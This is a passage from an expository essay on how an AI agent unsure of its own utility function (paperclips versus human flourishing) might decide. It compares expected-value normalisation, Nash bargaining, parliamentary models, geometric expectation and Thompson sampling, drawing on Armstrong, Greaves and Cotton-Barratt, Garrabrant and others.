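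Armstrong thinks diminishing returns explain much of the fear of all-or-nothing behaviour. People usually call this fear Goodhart's law, after the tendency of a proxy to become a worse guide to what we want once somebody optimises for it. His example is a robot on a row of three squares. One reward function gives 1 for each turn the robot spends on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right. If the robot has 50.1% credence in the first and 49.9% in the second, it goes left and stays there forever.

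He then makes the returns diminish very slowly, so that a turn on a square gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1) after n earlier turns there. A robot that discounts future rewards now visits both squares infinitely often, as long as neither of its credences is zero.

However, "infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. With credences of 99% and 1%, the robot won't leave the left square until another turn there is worth less than 1/99, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. Similarly, when the universe is divided, diminishing returns can give the less likely hypothesis a share too small to be useful. A hypothesis with a credence of 1% gets 1% of the universe under the logarithm, but only about 0.01% under the square root.

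The source of the diminishing returns also matters. Armstrong points out that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. That is a reason to balance the things people value, but it doesn't show that a second galaxy of balanced, flourishing lives is worth less than the first. Returns may also diminish for physical reasons, since even an agent that values every paperclip equally will use the nearest iron ore first. But if such an agent's returns are linear, a designer who inserts a square root to make it hedge has replaced the paperclip hypothesis with a different one.

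In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong shows how far the shape of a utility function can take an agent. The agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on things that people might care about, with diminishing returns to each. It knows five things that matter. It also knows that 100 of another 1,000 matter, but not which ones, and some of the 1,000 cost 40 times as much to improve. What it does depends on what it maximises:

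- If it maximises the average of the five known things, it spends 200 on each and ignores the rest.
- If it maximises the expected average of all 105 things that matter, it spends a little on the cheap uncertain ones and almost nothing on the expensive ones.
- If it maximises the expected level of whichever of the 105 is doing worst, it becomes much more cautious. Once there are 40 expensive items, the chance that at least one of them matters is about 99%, so it protects them all.

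This works because the designer has told the agent that value is fragile. The designer must also supply the list of candidates and know that more of each is better. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) replies that adding this kind of uncertainty doesn't fully defeat Goodhart's law.

### Putting two hypotheses on one scale

An agent that maximises the mixture needs a common unit for its utilities, whatever their shape. Boutilier used the axioms of decision theory to look for conditions under which averaging makes sense. He assumed that all hypotheses share the same best and worst outcomes, which gives every score a common meaning as a chance of the best outcome. But this still treats the difference between the worst and best outcomes as equally important on every hypothesis, when someone might be passionate about fruit on one hypothesis and almost indifferent to it on another.

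The 60/40 agent's hypotheses share no best outcome, so the nearest substitute is range normalisation, which gives each hypothesis's own best option a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. Both utilities were scaled this way in the first calculation above.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that range normalisation can give a hypothesis far too much influence. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a moral theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the two theories' scales equal in length. Lying moves her down the full length of the first scale, while saving a family of four moves her up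 the second by only about four parts in 20 billion. She must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

Their preferred method is variance normalisation, which rescales the hypotheses so that the values they give to all the options are equally spread out. Suppose the 60/40 agent might face a hundred options. On the paperclip hypothesis, 50 are worth 1 and 50 are worth 0. On the flourishing hypothesis, one is worth 1, one is worth 0, and the other 98 are worth 0.5. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so equalising the variance stretches the flourishing scale about sevenfold. This can reverse a decision:

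| | Paperclip value | Flourishing value | Score with equal ranges | Score with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| **Hospital** | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue from the idea that hypotheses with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. A hypothesis that rates all options the same has no influence, so they measure influence by the distance from such a hypothesis. If the options' values are treated as coordinates, equal distance means equal variance when distance is measured in a straight line, and equal range when it is the largest difference along any one coordinate. A second argument, adapted from the theory of voting power, also favours variance if it accounts for how much is at stake in each decision. They tentatively conclude that variance is best.

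Armstrong worked with them on these methods and is less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he objects that variance depends on details that every hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Suppose an agent chooses between options worth 0 and 1, and first sees a distant star that is equally likely to look slightly red or slightly blue. If it ignores the star, it has two policies, worth 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/4. If we also count policies that respond to the colour, there are four, worth 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the variance falls to 1/8. The range is 1 in both cases. Under variance normalisation, a hypothesis whose stakes lie in this decision would have its scale stretched by about 1.4 just because the agent can see the star. Range normalisation passes all of Armstrong's formal tests, but he finds it conceptually doubtful because it isn't clear why the worst possible outcome should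 affect the scale.

Normalisation also depends on the set of options. If the agent normalises separately for each decision and has only two options, normalising by range or variance makes the gap between them equally large on every hypothesis. The 60/40 agent would then choose paperclips whenever the hypotheses favour different options, even if making one extra paperclip meant losing a billion flourishing lives.

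With three equally likely hypotheses, the agent's preferences can also form a cycle. If the hypotheses rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore normalise over all the decisions an agent might face, weighting each by the agent's prior probability of facing it. They accept that this is much harder to calculate.

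### When the scale is itself uncertain

The agent could instead treat the scale as uncertain too, and average over it. Suppose it thinks the correct k is equally likely to be 1/2 or 3. The average is 1.75, which is above 1.5, so the agent devotes the universe to flourishing. But it could equally have fixed the flourishing unit and averaged over the value of the paperclip unit, which would be 2 or 1/3. That average is about 1.17, so the paperclip hypothesis contributes 0.6 × 1.17 = 0.7 against 0.4 for flourishing, and the agent makes only paperclips.

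The agent's beliefs about the scale are the same in both calculations. To average over possible scales, the agent needs a unit that stays fixed across them, which is what it lacked to begin with. If it adds credences about the right way to fix that unit, it faces the same problem when it averages over those ways.

One way to stop the regress is to pick a case where the hypotheses seem to agree, but the choice of case can determine which hypothesis decides what the agent does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with average utilitarianism, which values average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which values the sum. If we assume that the two assign equal stakes to choices in a world of one person, the total view determines almost every real decision about population, even when the agent thinks it much less likely. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people,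 the average view determines those decisions.

Another way to set the scale is to take it from the source of the hypotheses. If designers wrote both of the 60/40 agent's hypotheses, they could also state how much flourishing is worth a given number of paperclips. The scale would then be another part of the agent's values that the designers have to get right.

### Levi's alternative

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1990 that an agent needn't settle on a single weighting of its values. As London and Mohseni describe his procedure, the agent identifies the values at stake and considers every way of weighting them against one another. If more than one act is then admissible, the agent uses second-order values to choose among them. Levi had in mind situations where the agent lacks the time to reconcile its values, or where there is no uniquely correct way to trade them off.

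Suppose the 60/40 agent keeps its credences but allows any k from 1/2 to 3, and admits any act that is best for at least one k. With linear utilities, making only paperclips is best if k is below 1.5, making none is best if k is above 1.5, and every division is equally good if k is exactly 1.5, so every division is admissible. If the agent could narrow k to between 1 and 1.4, only the all-paperclip universe would be admissible.

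This approach avoids the false precision of a single k. It permits hedging but doesn't require it, because both extremes are admissible too. A second-order value such as "leave neither hypothesis with nothing" would rule out the extremes, but then that value, rather than the approach itself, would produce the hedging. The agent could also act incoherently over time, building a factory on Monday and knocking it down for a hospital on Tuesday, with each act admissible on the day. MacAskill and colleagues object similarly to a version of My Favorite Theory that permits whatever any of several equally likely theories permits, because it would let someone sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

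London and Mohseni suggest that reflection may sometimes make a weighting unnecessary. An agent that describes its options in more detail may discover one that is at least as good as the others on every value and better on at least one. They prove that the probability of discovering such an option is positive if the agent's uncertainty leaves enough room for it, but the conflict may remain even after reflection.

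### The case for staking everything

If the units are right and returns are linear, hedging lowers expected utility. An agent with the 60/40 uncertainty that gives everything to paperclips has a 60% chance of achieving all it could by its true values and a 40% chance of achieving nothing, so it expects to achieve 0.6 of the maximum. If it divides the universe 60/40, it expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and an even split gives 0.5. Few people would object to backing only the likelier hypothesis if the uncertainty were about facts. A miner who thinks the ore is 60% likely to be under the north field and 40% likely to be under the south field should do all her digging in the north if each day's digging there is as productive as the last.

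Armstrong adds an argument from behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose nobody yet knows which of the robot's two reward functions will turn out to be more probable, and the chances are even. If the robot will maximise the more probable one, each function has a 50% chance of giving reward on every turn after the short walk to its square. If the robot walks back and forth instead, it spends half its turns on the middle square, where neither function gives reward, so each function gives reward on only a quarter of the turns. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square should therefore agree in advance to maximising the more probable function, although she would regret it on learning that the left-hand function had a probability of 50.1%.

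The argument fails if the correct function is less likely than the others to dominate. A learning process that favours simple hypotheses will tend to give human flourishing a lower credence than paperclips because flourishing is more complicated to describe, and it may leave out the correct function altogether. Armstrong regards this as the hardest of his conditions to guarantee. But this problem lies in the credences, and the direct remedy is to correct them.

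Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report a similar objection to giving hypotheses an equal say, which is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If more is at stake on one hypothesis, an accurate calculation should show it. They reply that a hypothesis that is almost certainly false can then determine the result. For example, someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and give the remaining probability to a view on which a lie is justified only by a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views agree about the value of a life, maximising expected utility requires her to refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

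This reply gives a reason to limit the influence of an improbable hypothesis, but it doesn't show that every hypothesis deserves a share. Giving the two linear utilities in the first calculation equal ranges or equal variances leaves them on the same scale, so the agent still makes only paperclips. Requiring it to keep something for human flourishing needs a further premise. One option is that the hypotheses have no common unit, which would make bargaining between them attractive because bargaining doesn't need one. Another is that ending up with nothing of what one truly values is worse than the average reflects, and that avoiding this is worth an expected loss of 0.08.

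## Which decision rules keep a share for the less likely hypothesis?

If paperclips and human flourishing have no common unit, an agent can't average them without inventing one. It could still divide the universe between them, as two heirs can divide an estate without measuring which of them would enjoy it more. Bargaining theory studies divisions of this kind. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies it to people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and the paper's formulas also fit an agent that is unsure which utility function is its own. The agent treats each hypothesis as a party to a bargain, works out what a reasonable bargain would be, and carries it out.

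### The Nash bargain

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution in 1950. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the parties fail to agree. The solution is the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. Since some hypotheses are likelier than others, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version that raises each gain to the power of the agent's credence:

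$$\max_a \prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of option a on hypothesis i, dᵢ is that hypothesis's disagreement point and pᵢ is the credence in it.

Suppose the 60/40 agent gives a share x of the universe to paperclips, returns are linear, and each hypothesis gets nothing if there is no agreement. The agent then maximises

$$x^{0.6}(1 - x)^{0.4}$$

The logarithm of this expression, 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x), peaks at the same place. Its slope is zero when

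$$\frac{0.6}{x} = \frac{0.4}{1 - x}$$

which gives x = 0.6. Paperclips get 60% of the universe and flourishing gets 40%.

Doubling the flourishing function multiplies the product by 2⁰·⁴, about 1.32, whatever x is, so the peak doesn't move. Adding a constant to the function doesn't move it either, because the disagreement point rises by the same amount. The agent therefore doesn't need a common unit. An agent that averages logarithmic utilities also chose 60%, but doubling the flourishing function cut its share for paperclips to 43%, because the doubling multiplied the logarithm. In the Nash bargain, the doubling happens inside the logarithm, where it only adds a constant.

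The bargain also gives unlikely hypotheses a larger share than an average does. If utility on both hypotheses is the square root of the share, the Nash division is still 60/40, and a hypothesis with a credence of 1% still gets 1% of the universe, compared with about 0.01% when the square roots are averaged.

The division changes if returns diminish faster on one hypothesis than on the other. With linear returns to paperclips and square-root returns to flourishing, the agent maximises x⁰·⁶(1 − x)⁰·², and paperclips get 75%. Flourishing gets a smaller share because, on that hypothesis, giving up the last few galaxies reduces value only slightly.

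### Splitting a hypothesis in two

The credences in the exponents also stop the result from depending on how the designer lists the hypotheses. Without them, the 60/40 agent would maximise x(1 − x) and give each hypothesis half of the universe. Now suppose the designer lists two versions of human flourishing that differ only over the ideal length of a weekend. The factor (1 − x) then appears twice, and the agent maximises

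$$x(1 - x)^2$$

The share for paperclips falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and with ten versions of flourishing it would fall to 1/11, even though the agent has learned nothing that counts against paperclips.

With the exponents, two versions of flourishing at 20% each contribute (1 − x)⁰·² × (1 − x)⁰·² = (1 − x)⁰·⁴, the same as one version at 40%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence, and My Favorite Theory lacks it. Clone independence protects the bargain only if the credences don't depend on how the hypotheses are listed. A designer who initially gives every entry the same probability brings the problem back, because ten versions of flourishing will together hold ten times the credence of one.

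### What if there is no agreement?

Two people who bargain over a house can each walk away, and what each would then have is a matter of fact. Hypotheses can't walk away, so the designer has to choose the disagreement point. With linear returns, each hypothesis in effect first receives its disagreement value, and the bargain then divides whatever is left in proportion to the credences:

$$x = d_P + 0.6\,(1 - d_P - d_H)$$

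The choice can make a large difference:

| Disagreement point | Paperclip value | Flourishing value | Share for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst available result on each hypothesis | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| A lottery that picks each hypothesis's favourite option with a probability equal to its credence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Doing nothing, if half of the universe would flourish anyway | 0 | 0.5 | 30% |
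| An outcome that is much worse for paperclips than having none | −1.5 | 0 | 0% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the first three kinds of disagreement point and find no decisive reason to prefer any of them. A hypothesis gains bargaining power if it has little to lose from disagreement. In the last row, the more likely hypothesis has so much to lose that it gets nothing.

Using the worst available result brings a further problem, which one of their examples illustrates. Abdullah runs a grant programme and divides his credence between a utilitarian theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

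| | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash for poor communities** | 10 | 10 |
| **Leaflets promoting veganism** | 20 | 0 |
| **Eradicating a local disease** | 15 | 9 |
| **Injecting rats with random chemicals** | −50 | 0 |

Cash is better than the rat experiments on both theories, so Abdullah would never fund the experiments, but adding them as an option can still change his choice. Suppose the credences are equal. Without the rat application, the worst values are 10 on the all-animals theory and 0 on the other, and the Nash bargain picks disease eradication, with gains of 5 and 9. Adding the application lowers the worst value on the all-animals theory to −50. Cash now offers gains of 60 and 10, whose product of 600 beats the 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, so the bargain picks cash.

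Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst result only among efficient options. An option is efficient if no other option does better on one theory without doing worse on another. Normalising utilities by their variance has the same weakness and can be fixed the same way.

The Nash bargain is fairly good at limiting fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence decides everything. Sophie, who had 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying, had to tell the murderer the truth under range normalisation. Under a Nash bargain whose disagreement point is the worse of her two options on each theory, she would tell the truth with a probability of only 1%. A different disagreement point could still let the 1% theory decide. This happens if the disagreement point is no worse than lying on the theory that forbids it, and is worse than losing her family on the utilitarian theory by 99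 times the difference between losing and saving them.

This sensitivity gives separate agents a reason to make threats. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies bargains between agents that live in distant parts of the universe and can't communicate, but may reason alike. He describes a "threat point", which results when players choose what they would do without an agreement in order to strengthen their bargaining positions. Bargaining from that point can leave players worse off than if each had pursued its own goals. A designer can avoid this problem in the 60/40 agent by fixing the disagreement point in advance.

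### Deciding case by case or all at once

A Nash bargain can also give different answers depending on how much the agent decides at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to work on preventing human extinction or to homeless people nearby. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, which cares most about the donation, and a common-sense theory, which cares most about not killing. In the table, the utilitarian value comes first:

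| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevent extinction** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate problems, the Nash bargain is to toss a coin for each, because the theories disagree about both and have equal credence. The four combinations of choices are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as a single problem, the bargain is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction. This is worth 9 on both theories, because she follows each theory on the problem where its stakes are higher.

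The single plan is better here, but nobody can plan everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller grouping of decisions is arbitrary, and that the grouping can change the outcome of the bargain. Maximising expected value avoids this problem if the decisions are separable and the scale stays fixed, because choosing the best option in each decision then gives the highest total.

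The plan can even include situations that never arise. *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality* describes a bargain between the part of a person that wants to improve the world and the part that wants to play video games. The bargain covers all the lives she might have had. She spends most of her time doing good if she is unusually well placed to do it, and mostly plays games otherwise.

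For the 60/40 agent, a bargain this wide could leave one hypothesis with nothing, which the bargain was meant to prevent. Suppose that, before it knew anything about its surroundings, the agent thought it might be in a universe suited to paperclips or in one suited to people. An efficient bargain could assign the first universe entirely to paperclips and the second entirely to flourishing. If the agent then finds itself in the first, flourishing gets nothing, because its compensation was to come in a universe that didn't come about.

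### A share of the universe or a chance of all of it?

The Nash bargain doesn't guarantee the less likely hypothesis a share, even in a single decision. With linear returns, dividing the universe 60/40 is worth 0.6 on the paperclip hypothesis and 0.4 on the flourishing hypothesis. A lottery with a 60% chance of an all-paperclip universe and a 40% chance of an all-flourishing one has the same expected values. The bargain depends only on those values, so the agent is indifferent between the division and the lottery.

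Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious weakness. They describe James, who wants to split his donations between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure how much animals matter. The Nash bargain appears to justify the split, but it would equally justify tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one cause. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

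Even slightly diminishing returns break the tie in favour of division. If utility is the square root of the share, the 60/40 division is worth 0.77 on the paperclip hypothesis and 0.63 on the flourishing hypothesis, while the lottery is worth only 0.6 and 0.4. But bargaining was attractive because of the linear case, where maximising the average would put everything into paperclips.

An agent that chooses the lottery also has to stick to the result. Suppose its credences are equal and it tosses a fair coin, which comes up paperclips. If it then bargains again, it prefers another toss to a universe of nothing but paperclips, so it tosses again, and it would do the same after any result. This behaviour violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation itself as an objection, since any real alternative to maximising expected value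 must break one of the axioms.

They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value, mainly because of the coin and the arbitrary grouping of decisions. They think the best argument against this conclusion is that bargaining resists fanaticism better. For the 60/40 agent, the coin is the more serious problem, because preservation of value requires that the less likely hypothesis get an actual share, and the Nash bargain sometimes gives it only a chance.

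### Parliaments and proportional division

Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed an earlier, less precise version of the idea, a "parliamentary model" in which moral theories take part in an imaginary parliament. He called it a kind of metaphor, didn't think it was exactly correct, and said it left some details open.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives each theory delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, where a motion with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of passing. They treat the parliament as a general framework in which other approaches correspond to different rules of procedure. For example, if the largest party decides everything, the parliament follows My Favorite Theory.

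The 60/40 agent's parliament has 60 delegates for paperclips and 40 for flourishing. Majority rule lets the 60 take the whole universe, but proportional chances voting gives them only a 60% chance of getting it, so they have a reason to compromise. With square-root returns, every delegate prefers a 60/40 division to the lottery that would result if each voted for its own favourite. If all 100 vote for the division, it is certain to pass.

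Each delegate still has a reason to break the deal. A single delegate that switches its vote back to an all-paperclip universe creates a 1% chance of an outcome worth 1 on its hypothesis instead of 0.77. The parliament therefore needs a rule that holds delegates to their agreements. With linear returns, no division is better than the lottery for both sides, so the delegates have no reason to make a deal, and flourishing may again get only a chance of winning the lottery, with no guaranteed share.

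The agent can guarantee a share more simply by giving each hypothesis a fraction of its resources equal to its credence, then spending that fraction as the hypothesis recommends. This needs neither a common unit nor a disagreement point, but it can waste opportunities. Suppose asteroids provide 80% of the possible value on the paperclip hypothesis and planets provide 20%, while on the flourishing hypothesis those figures are reversed:

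| | Paperclip value | Flourishing value |
|---|---|---|
| **Divide the asteroids and the planets 60/40** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **All asteroids for paperclips, all planets for flourishing** | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second arrangement is better on both hypotheses, and the Nash bargain chooses it. An agent that averages these utilities also chooses it, because the arrangement's average utility is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an all-paperclip universe. When hypotheses value different resources, there may be little need for a special rule to protect the less likely one.

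Proportional division also assumes that, under each hypothesis, what happens in the rest of the universe doesn't matter. If human flourishing includes preventing suffering everywhere, and the paperclip factories cause suffering, a 40% share may protect little of what matters under that hypothesis. A bargain can include a condition that the factories cause no suffering, which might reduce the number of paperclips only slightly.

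### The geometric expectation

Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays, groups Nash bargaining with several other methods that maximise a geometric expectation. Where an ordinary expectation adds up values weighted by probability, a geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

$$G(u) = \prod_i u_i^{\,p_i} = \exp\Big(\sum_i p_i \log u_i\Big)$$

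The geometric expectation is the Nash product if each value is a gain over a disagreement point. Dividing the universe 60/40 gives a geometric expectation of 0.6⁰·⁶ × 0.4⁰·⁴, or about 0.51. Giving everything to paperclips gives 1⁰·⁶ × 0⁰·⁴ = 0.

Kelly betting, a way of deciding how much to stake on repeated gambles, also keeps a share for the less likely hypothesis. Suppose a gambler thinks red has a 60% chance of winning and black 40%, and a bookmaker returns twice the stake on the winning colour. If she bets all her money on red every time, her average winnings are higher, but she will almost certainly lose everything eventually. If she bets 60% on red and 40% on black, her money grows by 20% when red wins and shrinks by 20% when black wins, which compounds to about 2% growth per round.

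This parallel makes the 60/40 division look more natural, but the usual argument for Kelly betting depends on playing many rounds. An agent that divides the universe once has no later rounds in which to benefit from avoiding ruin, so it needs another reason to prefer the geometric expectation, such as fairness between hypotheses or the lack of a common unit. Three years later, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tried to rebuild Garrabrant's account from simpler parts and reported many open questions.

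### Thompson sampling as a hedge

Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its credences, also belongs to this group. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, an essay from the same series, Garrabrant derives it from a geometric expectation. For each hypothesis, take the probability that the agent will do what that hypothesis recommends, and maximise the geometric expectation of these probabilities. If q is the probability that the 60/40 agent builds the factory, it maximises

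$$q^{0.6}(1 - q)^{0.4}$$

This is the same expression as in the Nash bargain, with a probability in place of the share, so the answer is q = 0.6. If the agent maximised the ordinary expectation, 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), it would always build the factory.

The rule doesn't depend on how much is at stake under each hypothesis. This gives it some resistance to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, where an improbable claim dominates a decision because the reward would be enormous if the claim were true. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a million determines one choice in a million, however large the stakes. But the agent also ignores large stakes that ought to count.

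The outcome also depends on how the designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses. Suppose flourishing depends either on medicine or on food, with equal probability, and the agent can build a hospital, a farm, or a clinic with a kitchen. The clinic is almost as good as the hospital if flourishing depends on medicine, and almost as good as the farm if it depends on food. If the designer treats flourishing as a single hypothesis with uncertainty inside it, the clinic is the best option under that hypothesis. If the designer lists medicine and food as separate hypotheses, the hospital is best under one and the farm is best under the other. The agent then never builds the clinic, because it isn't the best option under either hypothesis.

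How well Thompson sampling hedges depends on how many separate choices the agent makes. If it draws a hypothesis separately for each of 1,000 equal plots of land, it will usually devote between 570 and 630 of them to paperclips, which is close to a 60/40 division. If it makes one irreversible choice for the whole universe, one hypothesis gets everything. The same happens if its first act is to release factories that copy themselves and can't be recalled, because later draws will have nothing left to allocate.

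Drawing one hypothesis at random is a worse hedge than always acting on the more likely one. If the 60/40 agent draws at random, there is a 24% chance that it truly values paperclips but draws flourishing, and a 24% chance of the reverse. So it has a 48% chance of achieving nothing by its true values, compared with 40% if it always chooses paperclips. A 60/40 division always achieves something, and on average it achieves at least as much as the draw.

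### Would the parties contract to become one maximiser?

All these rules face an objection from the theory of efficient bargains. Each of the agent's options can be plotted as a point, with its paperclip value on one axis and its flourishing value on the other. If the agent can choose by lottery, the points fill a convex region, because a lottery between two options lies on the straight line between them. Through any efficient point runs a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives each hypothesis a weight, and the efficient point maximises the weighted sum of the utilities. Treutlein applies this to his distant agents and shows that they can reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

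If the bargain is efficient, the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted average of the two utilities. With square-root returns, for example, an agent would choose the 60/40 Nash division if it weighted the utilities 0.55 and 0.45.

Hypotheses that can veto changes also have something to gain from making this arrangement permanent. Suppose the agent owns a workshop and will get a chance to exchange it for a school, then a chance to exchange the school for a mill:

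| | Paperclip value | Flourishing value |
|---|---|---|
| **Workshop** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **School** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Mill** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent accepts only exchanges that are no worse on either hypothesis, it refuses to exchange the workshop for the school, even though it could then exchange the school for the mill, which is better than the workshop on both hypotheses. A contract would fix this by allowing the first exchange on condition that the second follows. The agent would then rank the mill above the school and the school above the workshop, as an ordinary maximiser with equal weights would. Enough contracts of this kind could turn a committee of hypotheses into a single maximiser.

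One reply is that an agent which foresees both exchanges can accept them as a single plan and keep its vetoes for everything else. This works only if the agent knows what offers are coming. Otherwise it has to commit itself in advance, which again pushes it towards a single ranking.

The objection shows that an agent can't easily keep its hypotheses as permanently separate parties, but a single maximiser needn't leave either of them with nothing. If the agent fixes the weights at 0.55 and 0.45 and later discovers that returns are linear, it will make only paperclips. But it could have bargained over both possibilities beforehand. If linear and square-root returns had seemed equally likely, the Nash bargain would have given the hypotheses equal weights and assigned paperclips half of the universe under square-root returns and about 74% under linear ones. With equal weights and linear returns,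 every division has the same total, so the contract can specify one that leaves flourishing with about 26%. A lottery would satisfy the contract equally well, though, so this share is not guaranteed.

The agent could guarantee a share by using the product as its utility function for final outcomes:

$$U(x) = x^{0.6}(1 - x)^{0.4}$$

An agent that maximises the expected value of U is already an ordinary expected utility maximiser, so no contract between the hypotheses is needed to make it one. It scores both an all-paperclip universe and an all-flourishing one at 0, so any lottery between them also scores 0. The agent strictly prefers the 60/40 division, which scores 0.51.

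This agent will refuse some gambles that are better on every hypothesis. Suppose dividing the universe is wasteful, so that the best division yields only 0.45 on the paperclip hypothesis and 0.3 on the flourishing hypothesis. The lottery has expected values of 0.6 and 0.4, so it is better on both, but the agent chooses the division because its product is about 0.38 and the lottery's is 0. That choice is a mistake if expected utility on each hypothesis captures everything that matters. It is reasonable only on the earlier premise that ending up with nothing is worse than the average reflects.

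### Recent implementations

Some recent AI systems that handle several moral theories don't use bargaining. *MET* (2026) prompts a language model to choose how it will deal with moral uncertainty. The model can commit to one framework, compare several without reducing them to a single measure, choose the most probable answer, maximise expected value, or choose whatever leads to the least harm. None of these options divides resources between theories.

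*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that ranks moral theories instead of giving them credences. It first finds the efficient plans, then counts the grounds for regret in each outcome a plan might lead to. A theory gives grounds for regret if, by that theory, another plan turned out better and was also expected to. These grounds don't count if a higher-ranked theory favours the original plan. The planner multiplies each outcome's count by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

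They tested it on a story about Hal, who has lost his insulin and may die unless he takes some from his neighbour Carla, who may then die herself. One theory counted only harm to Hal and another counted only harm to Carla. The planner found eight efficient plans, and its choice depended on the ranking:

| Ranking of the theories | Expected value for Hal | Expected value for Carla | Total regret |
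|---|---|---|---|
| **Carla's first** | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hal's first** | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| **Equal** | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |

Giving the theories equal rank produced the same expected values as putting Hal's first, so equal rank didn't produce a compromise in this one small example. Kolker and colleagues also exclude random choices, partly because they consider randomness arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This rules out the lotteries in Nash bargaining and Thompson sampling. They contrast their planner with an earlier system by Ecoffet and Lehman, which does use credences. That system trains each theory to use a limited budget of votes at each step, so votes can be saved for the decisions that matter most under that theory.

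Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, keep the credences but let them vary with the situation and the action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot has too little computing power to predict the long-term effects of saving the insulin, so Szabo and Modgil reduce its credence in any theory that relies on such predictions, but only for the actions where the theory relies on them.

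This can lead the robot to reject an option that every theory ranks higher. Suppose it starts with 60% credence in a theory that always requires calculating consequences and 40% in one that requires it only where no rule applies. Both theories require calculation for the left-hand room, so they are equally unreliable there and the credences stay at 60/40. For the right-hand room, the second theory has a simple rule about saving lives, so the robot multiplies only its credence in the first theory by 0.1. After rescaling, the credences are about 13% and 87%.

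| | Left-hand room | Right-hand room |
|---|---|---|
| **Value on the first theory** | 1 | 0 |
| **Value on the second theory** | 4 | 3 |
| **Credences in the two theories** | 60%, 40% | 13%, 87% |
| **Weighted average** | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although going left is better according to both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an agent should prefer one option to another if every theory ranks it higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can occur with a broad class of rules for combining theories and adjusting credences.

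They argue that this is a version of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. They illustrate this with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

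The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. The robot makes the same mistake as the child who asked its mother for career advice and gave up reward on both careers, because both use different credences to judge different actions. The robot is actually unsure whether the insulin will be needed, which is a question of fact. It could reflect that doubt by lowering the value of the left-hand room on both theories and keeping its credences fixed. It might then still go right, but only if at least one theory favoured going right after the change.

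## Does an agent that hedges still want to learn which hypothesis is right?

The 60/40 agent limits what it can lose through ignorance by dividing the universe between paperclips and human flourishing, but it would do better to find out which hypothesis is true. An ordinary expected utility maximiser never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. An agent that bargains between its hypotheses may gain nothing from looking, and may even accept a loss to stay ignorant.

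### When free evidence is worth having

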